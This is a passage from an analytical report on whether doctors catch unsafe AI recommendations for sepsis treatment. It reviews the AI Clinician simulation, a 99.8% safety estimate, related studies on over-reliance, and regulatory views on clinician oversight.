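- a sentence on how much better the AI expected its dose to turn out than the alternatives
- the change in short-term risk of death that the AI predicted if the doses changed
- the five patient variables that had contributed most to the recommendation
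- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI during training

Nagendran and colleagues set out the usual argument for why explanations should protect patients. A doctor sees an unsafe recommendation and then the explanation for it. The doctor either notices a flaw in the explanation or finds nothing in it about the patient that would justify such an odd dose, and so rejects the advice.

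The study found no clear increase in how much doctors looked at the explanations when a dose was unsafe, though one might expect an increase if they relied on explanations in this way. They averaged 94 fixations on an explanation in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues attributed the additional attention to the AI screen "almost entirely" to the recommendation itself. But if 94 and 75 are averages for each of the four explanations, as the wording suggests, the explanations together drew 76 of the 258 additional fixations, or nearly 30%. The researchers calculated afterwards that their sample was too small to detect a difference of this kind, so a real increase may have gone undetected.

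Even a firm result on how much attention doctors paid to the explanations would not show whether the explanations helped, because a doctor can spot a bad reason at a glance. The experiment also had no trials without explanations, so it cannot show whether doctors would have stopped fewer unsafe doses without them.

The most serious weakness is that the explanations for each patient were identical in the safe and unsafe versions. Doctors who saw the AI recommend 900 ml of fluid an hour for the man with pneumonia got the same four explanations as doctors who saw it recommend 40. But the argument depends on a bad recommendation having an explanation that reveals the problem. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for the quality of the explanations. They kept the explanations the same because varying them would have required more experimental groups, and suggest that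 a better design would have six: safe or unsafe advice, each with a good explanation, a poor one or none. Doctors also saw all four explanations together, so the study could not show whether any one of them helped.

They cite other work to support the view that explanations fail as a safeguard, including a study in which explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor advice on antidepressants. They also rely on the discussion in the grade-prediction study, but that study's own statistics contradict its discussion.

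The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, far more favorably than the doctors in the vignette experiment had rated theirs. The exception was the past cases, which averaged 1.4. Relative to the space each explanation took up, the doctors looked at the past cases the most, perhaps because they contained the most text. Within each of the four types, ratings did not correlate with how much the doctors had looked at the explanation.

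### Why real wards could be harder

The researchers chose extreme doses because experts would not have agreed on which borderline doses were unsafe. They accept that this probably inflated the stopping rate. A real system might suggest a noradrenaline dose of 0.15 for a patient who needs 0.08, and the study did not test how many doctors would object to an error of that size.

For the same reason, it is a stretch to apply the results to language models. The group did so in a 2023 workshop abstract, *How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions?*, which treats the unsafe doses as potential hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and concludes that the clinical team would stop most of them. The 2025 paper points out that unsafe doses and hallucinations both come without warning and with as much confidence as good advice. But hallucinations are often more plausible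 than a twelvefold overdose.

Other conditions made the doctors' task easier than it would be on a ward. They had no time pressure and no other patients waiting, and they spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each case. They knew that researchers were watching, and in every trial someone asked them directly whether they would stop the AI. A third of the advice was unsafe, so a doctor who saw one absurd dose had good reason to be suspicious of the next. Doctors may lose the habit of checking when a system is nearly always right.

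Some features of the simulation may have put the doctors at a disadvantage. Intensive care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and leave the nurse to adjust the drug within a range, so prescribing an exact hourly dose was unfamiliar. In the simulation they could not change the sedation or the antibiotics. They also made only one decision per patient, whereas on a ward they could try a dose, see how the patient responded and correct it an hour later. Reviewing the dose would help them catch mistakes, though further AI advice could also influence them each time.

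The study took place in a single simulation centre. The researchers again used a convenience sample, with advertising aimed at Imperial's own hospital trust. A fifth of the participants, about eight doctors, had experience of AI research. Festor and colleagues found that this experience made no difference to the main results, though with so few doctors only a large difference would have shown up.

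## What the results mean for human oversight of medical AI, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the team combined the stopping rate from the simulation with its earlier count of hazardous doses in the Boston records. The project report for the York programme estimated that treatment would be safe in 99.8% of cases if doctors used the AI Clinician. This figure is the closest the research comes to a direct answer on whether a doctor's oversight makes the system safe, but it depends on some generous assumptions.

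### The 99.8% estimate

The calculation multiplies three rates. In about 16% of decisions, the patient is in one of the four conditions for which the team had defined a plainly wrong dose. The AI recommends the wrong dose in 12% of these hazard-prone decisions, and clinicians neither stop nor escalate 8% of the wrong doses.

0.16 × 0.12 × 0.08 ≈ 0.0015

That is about 15 unsafe treatments per 10,000 decisions. The first two rates match those in the hazard study by Festor and colleagues. In that study, the four conditions together covered 16% of the data points, and the retrained AI chose a hazardous dose at 12% of those. The estimate therefore applies to the safer, retrained version, not the system published in 2018.

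Most of the 99.8% does not depend on the doctor's check. Without it, the retrained AI would avoid the four hazards 98.1% of the time, and the doctors in the records avoided them 97.8% of the time without any AI. The four hazards cannot occur in 84% of decisions, so the estimate counts those decisions as safe whatever the AI recommends. For example, it would count a recommendation as safe even if the AI suggested twice the vasopressor that a patient with ordinary blood pressure needed.

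The 8% miss rate is also based on the assumption that every request for a second opinion ends with someone stopping the dose. Counting only the doses that doctors stopped outright raises the miss rate to 17% and the number of unsafe treatments to about 33 in 10,000. On these assumptions, the true miss rate is probably between 8% and 17%.

Both figures are rates per decision, and doctors make many decisions for each patient in intensive care. If a doctor consulted the system every four hours for three days, the patient would get 18 recommendations. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe treatment would be about 3% with the lower figure and 6% with the higher. In practice errors would probably cluster, so fewer patients would be affected, but some of them repeatedly.

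A more serious problem is that the miss rate comes from doses written to be obviously wrong, while the AI's hazardous doses include choices doctors often make themselves, such as leaving very low blood pressure untreated. A doctor who would make that choice has no reason to stop an AI that recommends it. The AI also learned from doctors' records, so it may share their blind spots. Multiplying the rates as if they were independent does not account for this.

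Some of the patients whom doctors left untreated may not have needed treatment. Festor and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, and suggested that doctors tolerated it in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The estimate may therefore overstate both how often the AI's advice is dangerous and how reliably doctors would catch it.

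### The cost of false alarms

The estimate leaves out the safe recommendations that doctors stop. My own calculation below applies the simulation's stopping rates to 10,000 recommendations, using the same hazard rates as before.

| | Hazardous doses | Other doses | All doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends | 192 | 9,808 | 10,000 |
| Doctors stop | 159 | about 2,840 | about 3,000 |
| Doctors allow | 33 | about 6,970 | about 7,000 |

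About one stop in 19 would prevent a hazardous dose. In the simulation, more than half did, but only because the researchers had made a third of the advice unsafe.

Calling the other 2,840 stops false alarms is a little unfair to the doctors. No correct dose exists for most of these patients, and "safe" in the simulation meant that the researchers considered a dose acceptable, not necessarily the best. A doctor who wanted to give the man with pneumonia 500 ml of fluid an hour instead of the AI's 900 might have had an equally good plan.

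How much harm these stops do depends on whether the AI's doses are better than the doctors' own. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, the registration of a hospital study, puts the potential benefit at a 10% relative reduction in deaths, or more than 1,000 lives a year in the UK. If that is right, doctors who reject 29% of good advice lose part of that benefit. But the estimate, like the disputed claims of 2018, is based on past records, and no trial has tested it. If the AI's doses are no better than the doctors', the stops mostly waste time. Doctors who disagree with three recommendations in ten may also stop consulting the system, which would prevent its errors from harming patients but leave little reason to install it.

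### Tests with less obvious errors

Venkatesh Sivaraman and his co-authors tested AI advice that was often poor but not absurd. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* used six complicated patients from a newer version of the Boston database and asked 228 American critical care physicians to treat four to six of them each. The physicians chose one of 14 to 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment for the next four hours. Five specialists who had not seen the AI's advice had already rated every option from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that patient.

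Each physician received one of three kinds of advice, and handled one case without any.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation scored 56.3%, far above the 31.8% they would have scored by following it. That is encouraging for human oversight, but physicians without AI scored 47.1%, so much of the gap reflects that they were better than the model at these cases. The improvement from 47.1% to 56.3% was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), and it was smaller still in the preregistered analysis, which used the full range of ratings. The study therefore does not establish that the AI improved physicians' decisions.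 Physicians did significantly better with the single recommendation than with the list of options to avoid (p = 0.002), though this difference was only narrowly significant in the preregistered analysis (p = 0.049).

Physicians also showed signs of over-reliance. Those who saw the AI's recommended plan chose it 26.8% of the time, while those without advice chose the same plan 8.0% of the time, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. When the AI's list of options to avoid included good treatments, the share of physicians choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. A doctor watching for dangerous doses would not catch that mistake, because the AI has not proposed a dose to stop.

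Many physicians who saw a single poor recommendation changed it, which seems to have helped them avoid a bad decision. They tended to pick a plan one step away from the AI's, such as the same amount of fluid with a different vasopressor decision. They chose such plans 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for physicians without AI, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). These neighbouring plans were optimal much more often than plans further away. Some physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

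In Faisal's simulation, doctors' doses also moved part of the way towards bad advice, which looked dangerous. The results may differ because in Sivaraman's cases the good answer was often very close to the AI's suggestion, so moving towards the suggestion helped. Moving a fifth of the way towards a suggestion of eight times too much noradrenaline would not help. The researchers added this analysis after collecting their data to explain the main result, so it needs testing on new cases.

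Less experienced people did much worse in a study described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to rate their concern about ten patients from 0 to 10. Patients heading for an emergency should have received high ratings. The participants saw each patient's data alone, with an AI's prediction, with the AI's notes on the relevant data, or with both.

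Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%. In its account, the university does not explain how the researchers calculated these percentages. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". The notes barely affected people's ratings, even when they contradicted the prediction.

Nearly all of the participants were students, so the result is weak evidence of how consultants would behave. It is still a useful contrast to the simulation, where doctors caught most of the bad advice. The students had to judge whether a plausible warning was right, while the doctors had to notice that a dose was extreme. The two groups also differed in training, so the comparison cannot show how much of the contrast came from the type of error.

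### Who should be responsible for catching errors?

Regulators often treat a clinician's review as a safeguard. In the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) note that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. They argue that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention, and that patients cannot rely on this review as a failsafe.

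Its opening example is a doctor who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's output could lead to unnecessary treatment. To overrule it, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and risks legal liability if the AI is right. In Faisal's simulation, doctors could stop the AI by answering a question, without paperwork or the risk of being sued. Doctors who had to justify every stop would probably stop the AI less often, so some dangerous doses would get through.

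Duke Health's *Comment* describes a paper by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen that sets four conditions for useful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. The simulation more than met the last three, since doctors had no time limit and could halt any dose by saying so. They achieved their 83% stopping rate under favourable conditions, except that they knew less about the system than regular users would, having been introduced to it that day.

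Festor and colleagues propose more modest remedies than Toro-Tobon's criticism seems to require. They want hospitals to brief users on what the system can and cannot do, make senior help available to junior doctors, and test systems in realistic settings before use.

Briefing is easy to provide and could help with worries about legal liability, but the Ohio State researchers concluded that a good AI and brief training are not enough to keep patients safe. Senior cover is harder to provide. Juniors in the simulation asked for help in 70% of trials, and a hospital that acted on every such request would need a senior doctor nearby for most of the system's recommendations, including at night. Many of those juniors wanted help before they saw the AI's advice, so the system would cause only part of this work, but it would not remove it.

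Realistic testing is the strongest of the three proposals. It answers part of Toro-Tobon's complaint because developers would have to show that doctors can catch their system's errors before relying on them to do so. Morey and his colleagues usefully add that people should be tested with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. Faisal's group tested acceptable and extreme doses, but doctors would find the mediocre advice in between hardest to judge.

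European law reflects a similar view of what an overseer needs. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. These duties do not yet apply. Even if doctors can override a system, the advice they reject can still influence what they prescribe.

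### Towards the bedside

Faisal told Schenker, in *Interview Of The Week*, that a company spun out of the AI Clinician was working on treatment and dosing across "major disease areas" with little publicity. He said its product gave individual treatment recommendations and the goal was to set the standard for AI-driven treatment. The experiments on doctors covered two treatments for one condition, so they offer little guidance on how well doctors would catch the product's mistakes for other conditions or treatments.

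In the same interview he described another system that predicts, with about 80% accuracy, which people are at risk of going into hospital within three months. He said general practitioners could use it to decide whom to see first, but he left open whether to tell patients directly. Used this way, the software would inform a professional's decision, as the AI Clinician does.

Imperial College London planned two hospital studies of the AI Clinician, XP1 and XP2. *AI Clinician XP1* records a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022 and a planned duration of about 19 months. Researchers would first run the system in "shadow mode" in two NHS trusts, comparing its recommendations with doctors' decisions without showing the recommendations to the doctors on duty. In a second stage, they would show clinicians the recommendations to find out whether clinicians accepted the tool and whether it worked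 technically. The registration lists a planned enrolment of 15 patients.

XP2 was to put the system on computers beside real patients. According to Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, it would run in four intensive care units, three at Imperial's trust and one at University College London Hospitals, with 64 participants. Doctors would say whether each suggested dose seemed appropriate, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would intervene if the dose were about to be given automatically. The last question was also used in the simulation, so XP2 could show how often doctors would stop doses the system actually recommended.

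XP2 could not show how reliably doctors catch dangerous advice. The retrained system would make only about 19 hazardous recommendations in every 1,000, too few for a precise estimate. XP2 was also open only to senior registrars, intensive care fellows and consultants, which excluded the most junior doctors. Its stated purpose was to check that the system could run on a working ward, in preparation for a large randomised trial of whether it improves patients' outcomes.

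According to the XP2 registration, the shadow-mode tests, in which off-duty doctors reviewed batches of patient data, were already complete, but a later copy of the XP1 entry still lists that study as enrolling. Imperial College London planned to run XP2 from February to June 2023 and last updated the XP2 entry on the planned start date. Neither study appears to have published results.
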